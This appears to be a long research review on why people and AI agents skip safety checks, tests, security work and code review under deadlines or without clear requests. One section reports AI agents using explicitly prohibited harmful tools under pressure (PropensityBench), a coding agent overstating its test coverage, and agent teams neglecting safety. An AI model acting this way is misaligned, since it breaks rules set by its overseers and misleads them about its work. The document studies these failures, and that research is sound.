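The doctors kept the checks that bear directly on a chest or throat infection, but they halved the examination of the nervous system, which the guidelines include because meningitis can begin with the same symptoms. The patients in these cases had ordinary viral infections, so the omission did no harm and the diagnoses were as accurate as before. The doctors still seem to have noticed a difference, since their average confidence in the diagnosis fell from 86% to 63%. Salman and Turhan's testers, by contrast, thought as highly of their work as before.

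Some omissions were unavoidable because the doctors could not ask for more time, but their choices still show what they put first. They put the likely explanation ahead of a rare but dangerous condition, much as developers might put checks that the product works ahead of the search for a rare security hole. Tsiga and colleagues compared more than twenty items, so one or two of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the fall in nervous system examinations is too large for that. Written cases are also a poor substitute for real patients, since seeing a drowsy patient might have prompted a hurried doctor to look further.

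Even with unlimited time, the doctors asked on average fewer than two of the ten recommended questions about the illness. Under time pressure, they asked 1.2. Lack of time explains part of the gap between the guidelines and what doctors do, but most of the gap in these questions existed without time pressure.

Time pressure can also make a check less effective when people do carry it out. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered medical questions first from their own knowledge and then using a literature search. Only the second stage was under time pressure. Participants under high pressure improved from 31% correct to 41%, while those under low pressure improved from 36% to 65%. Everyone had access to the search, so a record of whether it was available or used would have shown little of this difference.

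### AI agents under pressure

Companies now give AI agents much of the work in which people take shortcuts, including programming. An agent has no career to protect, but it learned from human writing, and its developers trained it to complete tasks. Either influence could lead it to set a rule aside to meet a deadline.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, using 979 fictional workplace scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the control of AI systems themselves. In each scenario, the agent could complete its task with either a safe tool or a harmful one. Its instructions named the harmful tool, prohibited it and described the damage it would do. This was like giving people a mandate without a gate, because nothing blocked the agent from using the prohibited tool. Both tools were simulated,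 so they could do no real harm.

The safe tool then failed every time. The agent got an error message and an assurance that the underlying system was at fault, not how it had used the tool. If the agent gave up or used all of its 12 turns, it received a message that added pressure. This could happen up to 12 times. In the time-pressure version, the messages used a scale of deadlines, from more than six months away to less than an hour. They also described growing losses from delay and came from increasingly senior people. Other versions used pressures such as financial losses or a shortage of computing resources.

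| Share of scenarios in which the agent used the prohibited tool | Before any pressure | By the end of the time-pressure version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 82% |
| Average of all twelve models | 19% | 46% |

When the researchers asked the agents whether they were allowed to use the prohibited tool, the agents said no in more than 99% of cases on average, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the violations. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name while keeping the same explicit warning raised the average violation rate across all kinds of pressure from 47% to 64%. More capable models, as judged by people's ratings in everyday use, were not reliably safer.

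The table shows the combined effect of deadlines and other changes. As the pressure grew, the agent also saw the safe tool fail repeatedly and had more opportunities to break the rule. An agent that resisted for the first 12 turns could face up to 144 more. A single use of the prohibited tool counted as a violation for the whole run, so the share of runs with a violation could only go up as the turns continued.

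The content of the messages may have mattered less than it seems. All six kinds of pressure led to similar averages, between 43% and 49%, though they shared little besides the failing tool and the extra turns. Violations also came early. Across all kinds of pressure, an average of 23% of a model's violations followed the first and mildest message, while the last six messages together accounted for 11%. This is partly because the most easily swayed agents had already dropped out, but if agents mostly gave way when deadline pressure was most severe, we would expect more violations after the later messages.

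Other evidence suggests that the messages had some effect. In some models, more than 90% of violations came immediately after a pressure message, and agents often cited the pressure when they explained their choice. To separate the two influences, researchers would need a comparison group of agents that met the same errors and had as many turns but received neutral messages.

The scenarios also differ from an ordinary deadline because the safe route never worked. A software team can usually finish the security review if it accepts a delay, but these agents could only break the rule or fail. They were free to give up, and GPT-4o did so at about half of the pressure levels. The results are therefore better evidence of whether an agent will accept failure than of whether it will take the slower of two workable routes. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide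 to the agents that companies use now.

Experiments on programming are closer to the case of the skipped test. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave three coding agents different amounts of time to write tests in Java and Python. With a limit of 60 seconds, the average score for whether the tests ran successfully was 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python. The scores rose sharply with more time. The agents normally write a test, run it and repair it, and they often ran out of time before finishing. The limit cut their work off, as it did for the doctors, so these results don't show that an agent would choose to skip checking because someone told it to hurry.

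Coding agents also neglect checks when nobody is hurrying them. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent that was told to test as much as possible of one component of a program. It stopped early and reported that it had "generated and verified" the tests, which exercised only 31% of the branches (the alternative paths the code can take). This is a single example, but the paper also describes a wider tendency of agents to test simple code and avoid complicated logic.

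*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on longer jobs, chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They finished fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The main problem was verification, as agents would overlook a mistake and then build on it. Agents assigned to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

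These failures fit the multitask model better than they fit deadline pressure, though in a hurried project they could easily be mistaken for shortcuts taken to save time. *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of GitHub's coding agent, is subtitled "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested", which also nearly describes the teacher whose bonus depends on test scores. A fair test of deadlines would give the same agent the same programming task with and without a message that time was short, allow enough time to do everything in both cases, and count the checks it ran.

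### From one session to a working year

The experiments on people can isolate the effect of time pressure far better than a comparison of real projects could, because the researchers decided who worked under pressure and when. But the kind of pressure varied. The Finnish students could take longer if they accepted a lower reward, and their total output barely changed. The Greek doctors did not have that option, and they dropped steps. A fixed release date is more like the doctors' time limit, so the Finnish result is a poor guide for teams that face one.

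Data from ordinary medical practice suggest that the effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. *Physicians under Pressure* reports that general practitioners in England prescribed 6.4% more broad-spectrum antibiotics as pressure on them increased, which the study treats as a departure from clinical guidelines. This effect is small compared with the halving of an examination in Thessaloniki, although the two outcomes are too different for a direct comparison. *Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence* (van den Berg, de Bakker and colleagues, 2009), which used a national survey in the Netherlands, suggests that whether doctors follow a recommendation may depend more on how long it takes than on how busy they are. If the same is true of software, shortening a security review could do more to get it done than reducing the team's workload.

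Field studies like these cannot control who comes under pressure, but they include consequences that the experiments leave out. The students in Basten and colleagues' laboratory had no lasting reputation at stake, and no patient or customer came to harm. Such consequences could make people either more or less willing to take risks. A developer worried about a promotion has more reason to hide a delay than a student who might lose 67 cents, while a developer who has met the people who depend on the software may be more reluctant to take the risk.

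The experiments were also too short to show the capability trap, because students who wrote worse tests did not have to repair the program months later. Sessions of an hour or two also cannot show how constant hurry affects motivation, and Mäntylä and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold over longer periods. Organisations under lasting pressure can also change how they work. When Firefox moved to more frequent releases, the project narrowed its regression testing (checking that old features still work), hired contractors and relied less on its large community of volunteer testers.

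## Experiments and field studies on security work nobody asked for

Developers also skip security work when they have plenty of time. They may not know how to do it, nobody may have asked them to, or each person may assume it is somebody else's job. The result looks the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training or better tools can help developers who don't know how to do the work, a sentence in the instructions can ask for it, and a manager can make one person responsible for it.

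### A password task with and without a request

A website that stores its users' passwords as plain text exposes all of them to anyone who steals the database. Developers can prevent this with a hash function, which turns each password into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A good system also adds random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two users with the same password have different hashes. It then repeats the hashing many times to slow down an attacker who tries billions of guesses.

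In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students in Bonn a working day to write the code that registers users for a university social network. They asked half to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy Java programming tools were to use, and did not mention security. None of these ten students stored the passwords securely.

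The researchers then enlarged the study to 40 students and reported the results in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018). Of the 20 students who were asked for security, 14 attempted a secure solution. Two of the 20 who were not asked attempted one, but both gave up and handed in insecure code.

Many students said they would have done better for a real employer. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested this by hiring 43 freelancers online to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site. The researchers posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer, and told the freelancers about the research only after paying them. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the study with freelancers who knew from the start that it was research.

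| Participants who stored passwords with some security | With a request | Without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real (first submission) | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

The freelancers did no better when they believed that real users would depend on their code, so the students' excuse explains little. In the start-up study, the researchers assigned the request at random, so the request very probably caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain. The request multiplied the odds of a secure first submission by an estimated 6.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 37.

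*Don't Blame Developers!* compares 36 professional developers in companies with the students and freelancers. The company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, but being asked for security still made a significant difference to what they did.

### When people lack the skill

In the table, even weak hashing counts as some security. Of the 21 freelancers in the start-up study who received the request, eight did not hash the passwords, and only five reached six points out of seven, the score for industry best practice. Some used Base64, which rewrites data in a different alphabet and can be reversed instantly by anyone. One freelancer who chose it thought it "very tough to decrypt". Others used MD5, an old hash function that modern computers run fast enough to make passwords easy to guess.

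A second stage of the start-up study helps to separate the effect of skill from that of the request. When freelancers submitted plain-text passwords, the researchers wrote back and asked for secure storage. Fifteen of these freelancers had not been asked for it at the start. Eleven of the 15 then hashed the passwords, so they could have provided at least basic protection the first time. One called the job "a piece of cake" and finished it in ten minutes, although he used MD5 without a salt. Only three of the 15 reached best practice. Most of them therefore lacked up-to-date knowledge as well as a request, but the lack of knowledge became visible only after they were asked.

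Knowledge did not lead people to do the work unasked, either. In the first student study, one participant rated their own security expertise at 23 out of 28 and scored zero for password storage. Another rated theirs at 8 and scored six, but that student had been asked for secure storage and used Spring, a framework with a ready-made component for it. In the enlarged study, half of the students had Spring and the other half had to assemble a solution themselves. Among those who stored passwords with some security, all but one of the Spring users scored six, while the others scored between two and six. The component made up for a lack of skill but gave students no reason to look for it, and nobody without the request stored passwords securely in either framework.

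A vaguer prompt seems to improve security less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers told to start by writing a specification stored passwords only slightly more securely than the rest. Across the study, 38% of developers remembered to hash the passwords and 14% remembered to salt them.

The freelancers also seem to have treated security as extra work. When the job paid €100, 12 of 18 accepted an offer that left security out, but only 11 of 31 accepted one that included it. One freelancer who received the later message asked for another €20. Several said that security belonged in the client's requirements. That is reasonable for someone on a fixed fee, but Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith note in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (2022) that clients without a technical background rarely ask for security.

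### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

A code review might catch what the programmer left out, but reviewers can overlook security for the same reason. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, mostly professional software engineers, review 160 lines of Java online. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code, which wrote the user's email address and password to a log file after a database error and hashed passwords with MD5. They randomly assigned each reviewer one of four sets of instructions.

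| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Review it for security with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Review it for security with a seven-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

On average across the two flaws, the instruction raised the chance of finding one from 12% to 54%, which is between four and five times as high and a very large effect for one change in the instructions. Braz and colleagues write that it made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds.

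The reviewers' explanations suggest that the instruction worked by directing their attention. Those without it most often said they had missed the logged password because they were focusing on something else, such as the structure of the code. One who missed the weak hash assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". Among reviewers who had the instruction and still missed the weak hash, most blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. As with the freelancers, the request could not make up for a lack of skill.

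Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone, even though each covered both flaws. A checklist can remind a reviewer to judge the hash function, but it doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is fine. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 and decided "that it was a good choice". But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Everyone with a checklist also had the instruction, so the experiment cannot show how a checklist would affect reviewers who had not otherwise thought about security.

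More than two thirds of the people who opened the experiment did not finish it. If people with little interest in security were more likely to leave once they saw the instruction, the results would exaggerate its effect. The groups with the instruction did not end up smaller than the group without it, which makes this less likely. A bigger limitation is that the reviewers read the instruction only once, just before a single review. It might have much less effect if they saw it at the top of every review for a year.

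### After the audit and the training

In *Can Security Become a Routine?*, Poller and colleagues (2017) followed a software development group over a longer period. Security consultants had tested the group's product, reported the vulnerabilities they found and trained the group, and the researchers continued to observe it afterwards.

The developers came to understand security better and dealt with the reported vulnerabilities as part of stabilisation, their existing routine for making the product reliable. They did not change how they developed new features, where security remained "intangible". Members of the group acknowledged that something needed to change but defended the organisational structure that prevented it.

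An audit report fits easily into a repair routine because each vulnerability is a task that someone can finish. Preventing new vulnerabilities adds work to every new feature, and the results are as hard to measure as those of the neglected tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The consultants had in effect asked for specific repairs and taught some skills, but neither gave anyone the time or authority to change how the group built features.

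The study followed one group, with no comparison group that went without the audit, so it cannot show how often such efforts fail. It shows that better understanding and a recognised need may not be enough. It is also a reason to be cautious about the large effects in the password and review experiments, where people had to act on a request only once.

### When everyone is responsible

Evidence about ownership is hard to get from companies, because a manager who appoints someone to look after security usually changes other things too. Researchers can control the arrangements more closely with AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, for each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

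In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated.

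In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

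The team had the same underlying skills and stated safety goal as the single agent. The difference was that nobody in the team had the job of making sure the finished program was safe. Srinivasan and colleagues call the result diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help in an emergency. Teams tested the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed missed cases less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed.

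The researchers then tried several remedies. A group chat helped some models but not others. Reviews did not reliably help, whether the manager, separate reviewers or the coders themselves did them, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem it saw did not reliably help either. Results were better when the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and best when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone.

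The table shows average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points. It includes a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
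| Team with safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with both | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead closed the gap in the sepsis task but had almost no effect on average in the recommender task. Only combining the safety lead with the specification worked fairly consistently, and even then one model's recommender fell well short. In a third task, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised one older model's ethics score above that of a single agent.

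The explanation is also stronger for the sepsis task. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the difference between single agents and teams disappeared, compared with 16% for the recommender. These percentages do not prove that the missing checks caused the harm, because the researchers observed the checks rather than assigning them. Another AI model identified the checks from the agents' transcripts and was given the outcome of each run. This could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

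The ordinary team's coders could not message one another, so ownership was not the only difference between that team and the single agent. Comparing teams where everyone was responsible with teams where one agent was responsible is more informative, because both instructions asked for safety and allowed agents to fix other agents' work. In the sepsis task, making one agent responsible was clearly more reliable. It is uncertain whether human teams would respond the same way. A developer may worry about blame or offending a colleague, while an AI agent may keep to its part of the job because its training rewarded it for following instructions closely.

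### What a deadline adds

None of these studies was designed to vary the time available, but one of the pilots for the first password study did so by accident. The researchers told seven students to expect four to five hours of work, and the students took five and a half on average. Those who ran over the estimate became frustrated and gave up, and the researchers received code that was insecure or did not work. They then announced a full eight hours, raised the pay from €60 to €100 and made it clearer when the task was complete, and the next 20 students completed the study as planned. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the pilot only suggests that the short estimate caused the problems.

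A deadline may make little difference to people who haven't been asked for security work. The students who weren't asked had a whole day, and none of them stored passwords securely, so less time could hardly have made them do less, and more time probably would not have helped. Time matters more once someone has asked, because security then competes with other tasks for the remaining hours. The freelancers who added it on request took a median of about three hours to send new code. A manager who extends a deadline without asking for the security work may just get more features.

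A deadline can make a lack of skill more harmful, because people have less time to look up what they don't know. In the student studies, everyone who produced a secure solution had copied code from elsewhere, so the quality of their solutions depended on finding a good example. In the code review experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. But the reviewers chose their own pace, so the more careful ones may have taken more time.

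The effect on ownership is the least certain, since Srinivasan and colleagues did not put their agents under deadline pressure. Developers can only test the whole system once its parts fit together, which in most projects is shortly before the release. By then each developer is busy finishing their own part and has good reason to leave the test to somebody else. A named owner cannot leave it to others, but may have to ask for a delay, which carries the same risk to their reputation that leads developers in Austin's game to take shortcuts. An owner without the authority to postpone the release may therefore take the blame for a skipped check they could not prevent.

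## What developers do and say about testing, review and deadlines

In the experiments on passwords and code review, researchers chose the task and what to ask for. To learn how often developers skip optional work in their own jobs, researchers can record them as they program, study the traces they leave in company systems, or ask them. Recordings and traces are more reliable than developers' own answers, because programmers are poor at estimating how much testing they do.

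### How much programmers test

Programmers usually write code in an editor that can also run tests. For *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues monitored 2,443 software engineers in four such editors over two and a half years. In an earlier study, from 2015, Beller and colleagues monitored 416 engineers for five months and recorded more than 13 years of combined working time. These engineers believed they spent half their time on tests, but the recordings showed they spent a quarter. Most did not test, and the engineers rarely ran tests in the editor.

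The engineers had installed the monitoring plug-in themselves, and it gave them feedback on their habits. One user, a software quality consultant, had estimated that tests took up 20% of the time and learned that the actual figure was 6%.

The gap between how much developers say they test and how much they actually test is a reason for caution about surveys. A developer who reports spending half their time on testing may sincerely believe it. A team that overestimates how much it tests may also overestimate the time it can save by cutting tests before a release.

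People who install a plug-in to learn about their own testing are probably more interested in the subject than most programmers, so the true average could be lower still. But a plug-in in the editor cannot record tests that run elsewhere, such as on a company server after each change, and engineers who rely on those tests have less need to run them in the editor. The paper on the larger group also does not try to prove that more testing leads to better software, as noted in It Will Never Work in Theory's short 2021 review, *Developer Testing in the IDE*.

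The engineers in the earlier study neglected tests over five months of ordinary work, not only in the last days before a release. Deadline pressure may explain why a team that normally tests stops, but many teams did little testing to begin with.

The recordings don't show when releases were due. A change in a project's release schedule can reveal more about deadlines. The best-known case is Firefox, which narrowed its regression testing when it began to release more often. Testers there also worked closer to the release date, and the date shaped more of what they did, according to Kuutila and colleagues. Some of the narrowing may have been sensible, since a small release contains fewer changes that could break old features. But if testing comes at the end of a short cycle, any earlier delay leaves less time for it.

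### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its developers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months with the help of AI. The company would measure productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The typical pull request grew, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Code review changed much more.

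| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because more people were contributing. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

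Careful review had also become slower. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company regained its overall speed by letting more changes skip this slower review. Individual reviewers were looking at less, and late in the study the company also began to let some changes through after an AI review and an automatic approval.

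This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. The target counted the changes a developer wrote, so reviewing a colleague's pull request added nothing to the reviewer's own count. But the target was probably not the main cause. Output rose by only about 10% when the company announced the target. It rose by about another 12% when a developer started using AI tools, and kept rising as they used them more. The tools would have given reviewers far more code to check even without a target. The study covered a single company, so it offers no comparison with reviews at a similar firm that had the tools but no target.

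The decline in human review was also not specific to code written by AI, since people had less time for every change. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were just as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

There was also no clear sign that developers dropped tests to reach the target. Pull requests for maintenance, which include tests and documentation, grew as fast as pull requests overall. This evidence is rough because the researchers sorted pull requests by title and similar clues, and many developers put tests in the same pull request as the feature.

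### Why a revert rate can miss the harm

If worse review had let more bad code through, we might expect the company to revert (undo) more changes, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other downsides.

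The number of reverted changes can grow even when the share reverted stays the same. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 of them. If it later merges 3,100 and reverts 62, the rate is still 2%, but its customers may have run into three times as many faults. The researchers estimate a smaller increase here, with reverts per developer rising about 1.4 times by April 2026 while all pull requests rose 1.8 times.

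A revert also requires somebody to notice a problem, usually within days. A flaw like the logged password in the code review experiment may not lead to a revert, because the program still works normally. Less review can itself keep the revert rate low, because fewer people read the code and can find such flaws.

Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. looked for such repairs but could not link a bug fix to the change that caused the bug, because they had no data on which files each change had touched. They also had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

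Little may still have been lost. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line, and an AI reviewer may catch faults that a tired colleague would miss. The company could check by having security specialists count the flaws in a random sample of merged changes, some with human review and some without.

### Review at companies that build AI

Human review may also be declining in some of the code that AI developers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) analysed 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Among those without such traces, a person other than the author formally reviewed about 80%, the same rate as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

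The rate of human review was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors were responsible for it. The rate was lowest for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators". People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. These contributors had received less review than others even before AI agents arrived.

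Companies usually keep their most sensitive code private, such as the code that trains or monitors their models, so public repositories are an imperfect guide to that work. The figures also leave out informal reviews, where a colleague reads the code without recording it. But the figures suggest that average review rates are a poor measure of risk. An organisation that reviews 80% of changes could still have one prolific contributor whose work hardly anyone reads.

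Many developers already use AI for some of the reading in code review. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. This adds work, since 89% checked whether the AI's comments on pull requests they were reviewing were valid. Interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, and the survey doesn't support the idea that AI review eliminates the burden of AI-written code.

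### What developers say about trade-offs

Recordings and company data show what people did but seldom why. Two surveys asked developers about their reasons. *How Developers and Managers Define and Trade Productivity for Quality* (Storey, Houck and Zimmermann, 2022) reports a January 2020 survey of Microsoft staff. *An Empirical Study on Developing Secure Mobile Health Apps* (Aljedaani, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of people in 25 countries who build apps for patients and doctors.

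| Who answered | What the researchers asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 131 Microsoft developers | Whether they had ever had to make trade-offs between productivity and quality | 52% traded quality for productivity, 34% did not, 14% unclear |
| 34 Microsoft managers | Whether their team had had to make explicit trade-offs between the two | 59% traded quality for productivity, 38% did not, 3% unclear |
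| 97 developers of health apps | Whether they agreed that deadlines press developers to compromise security requirements and testing | 67% agreed, 33% disagreed |

Microsoft's developers answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers. Because the question was whether they had "ever" made such trade-offs, the 52% could include someone who had made one in ten years and someone who made one every week. The survey therefore shows that many developers have made such trade-offs, but not how much work they affect.

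Many respondents blamed deadlines. One wrote, "I often have to take shortcuts to meet tight deadlines." Others blamed old code that nobody dared to repair, or said colleagues were waiting for a first version. In a small-scale example of the capability trap, one developer described choosing simpler tests when the proper ones would have taken more effort than the feature itself, and said that this "hits us in the head later".

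About a third said they did not trade quality away. One manager's team, about to ship a new product, had decided to stop all feature work three months before the release. Another manager wrote, "We rather be later than wrong." Such teams also face deadlines, but they cut features or release late before they sacrifice quality.

One developer thought that the pressure to compromise was "mostly imagined", and another part of the survey partly supports this. When asked how their managers defined productivity, 53% of developers mentioned activity, such as the number of tasks finished or bugs fixed. Only 21% of managers defined it that way, while 67% mentioned performance, which included the quality of the results. The multitask model assumes that workers know what their employer rewards, but some developers at Microsoft may have guessed wrong and cut quality to please managers who would have preferred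 them not to. However, a manager who praises quality in a survey may still promote whoever finishes the most tasks.

Storey and colleagues invited 1,500 developers and 720 managers to take their survey, and 9% of the developers and 5% of the managers replied. The true share who trade away quality could be lower than the survey found if people with a grievance about quality were more likely to answer, or higher if the busiest people had no time to respond.

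The health app survey is more directly about safety, but its 67% is harder to interpret. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements the researchers had written from earlier research. People tend to agree with plausible statements, and these respondents agreed with most of the ones they saw. Deadlines were also not the most widely recognised problem. More respondents agreed that developers had little or no budget for security (85%), knew too little about it (80%) or lacked help from security experts (70%).

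Two thirds of respondents also agreed that app testers should decide about security flaws. The code reviewer who expected a separate security assessment made a similar assumption. If a small team has no tester with security training, that decision may not get made.

Aljedaani and colleagues recruited their respondents through social media, personal contacts and recommendations, and by writing to more than 1,300 app developers whose addresses were public. Only 29 of the 97 responses came from developers they had found on GitHub and Google Play, so the sample may be far from typical. The statement also concerned pressure on developers in general, so someone could agree with it without ever having skipped a security test.

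Both surveys may also overstate the effect of deadlines, because blaming a deadline puts the fault on somebody else. It is easier to write "we ran out of time" than "I didn't know how to do it" or "I find testing dull". Even sincere developers may be wrong about what they would do with more time, like the students who said they would have stored passwords securely for a real employer.

### When studies blame lack of time

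Ghanbari, Vartiainen and Siponen (2018), in *Omission of Quality Software Development Practices*, searched for research on why developers knowingly skip recommended practices. Out of 4,838 studies, they found only 19 that dealt with the question. Skipped testing and quality control came up most often, in 57% of the 19 studies, followed by shortcuts in design and programming in 42% and missing documentation in 31%.

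Eleven of the 19 studies gave lack of time as a cause. This is not strong evidence that deadlines are to blame, because two of the eleven contained no data and most of the others relied on interviews or questionnaires, which have the same weakness as the surveys.

Two studies, one of project records and one of code comments, differ on whether pressure leads developers to take shortcuts. The first examined ten projects at a Dutch company that made software for industrial devices. When a project had started slowly or wasted its budget, developers relaxed the official process and left out important tasks, especially if their managers were not committed to it. The second searched the code of four large open-source projects for comments in which programmers admitted to a makeshift solution. More experienced developers left more of these comments, but neither release pressure nor the complexity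 of the code affected how many there were.

The open-source result is the clearest exception to the usual pattern, in which deadline pressure leads to shortcuts. However, it covers only the shortcuts that programmers noted in comments, and a programmer in a great hurry may not stop to write one. Open-source projects also often depend on volunteers, who can postpone a release more easily than a company with a contract.

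Other causes in the review help explain why testing gets cut. Testing comes late in a project, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it. One of the 19 studies describes it as a "cushion" that managers can squeeze when design and programming overrun. In another, managers trusted the developers so much that they left testers out of the planning. They then underestimated how much testing the project needed and skipped some of it when money and time ran short. The planning had made those cuts likely before the deadline approached.

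Ghanbari and colleagues also found studies in which people neglected the work because they saw little value in it. In one small telecommunications company, managers and developers considered design reviews a waste of time and preferred to get on with the "real" software, a view that more time would not have changed.

### Does quality fall under pressure?

If developers skip tests and reviews when they are short of time, the software should have more defects. In a review by Kuutila and colleagues, which covered both company studies and experiments, nine studies found that time pressure reduced quality and three found the opposite. Seven found that pressure made work more efficient, two found that it raised efficiency up to a point and then lowered it, and two found that it made work less efficient.

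The count of nine to three is less informative than it looks. The three studies are also among the nine, because each measured more than one outcome or type of pressure and got mixed results. The count also leaves out two studies of company projects that found no significant effect. One is the early study by Nan, Harter and Thomas. In the other, Hale and colleagues (2011) compared projects with rushed and normal schedules at a company with a well-defined development process. They expected more defects in the rushed projects but did not find them. Several of the nine also had weak results. In one of them, which studied projects at companies with the highest rating for process maturity, schedule pressure was associated with more defects, but a link that strong would appear by chance about 40% of the time.

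A mature process might protect quality, for example by making reviews hard to skip, which would explain why rushed projects at companies with such processes did not clearly have more defects. But a study can also miss a real effect if it covers too few projects or measures pressure badly. Kuutila and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds nothing, so there could be more exceptions than the published studies show.

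Most of the evidence still links time pressure to lower quality, and some of the effects are large. In one study of projects spread over several locations, the expected number of defects was 47% higher where signs of time pressure were strongest than where they were weakest. The researcher inferred pressure from how unevenly work was distributed across months. A chaotic project could have both an uneven workload and many defects for other reasons, so time pressure may not have caused all of the difference.

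A study at one telecommunications company attributed 40% of defects to time pressure, but the share varied by type of defect. It was 70% for faulty algorithms, where the software did its job wrongly or inefficiently, and only 17% for missing or wrong functions. We would expect this difference if hurried developers protect what a customer will notice. However, the percentages depend on somebody's judgement of what caused each defect, and that person may have blamed time pressure because it was a familiar explanation.

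At another telecommunications company, a tight budget had a similar effect to a tight deadline. A technical problem affected many teams and needed one proper company-wide solution, but at least a dozen teams each made a cheap patch to protect their own budgets. Although this made sense for each team, the company paid for the same shortcut at least a dozen times and still had the problem.

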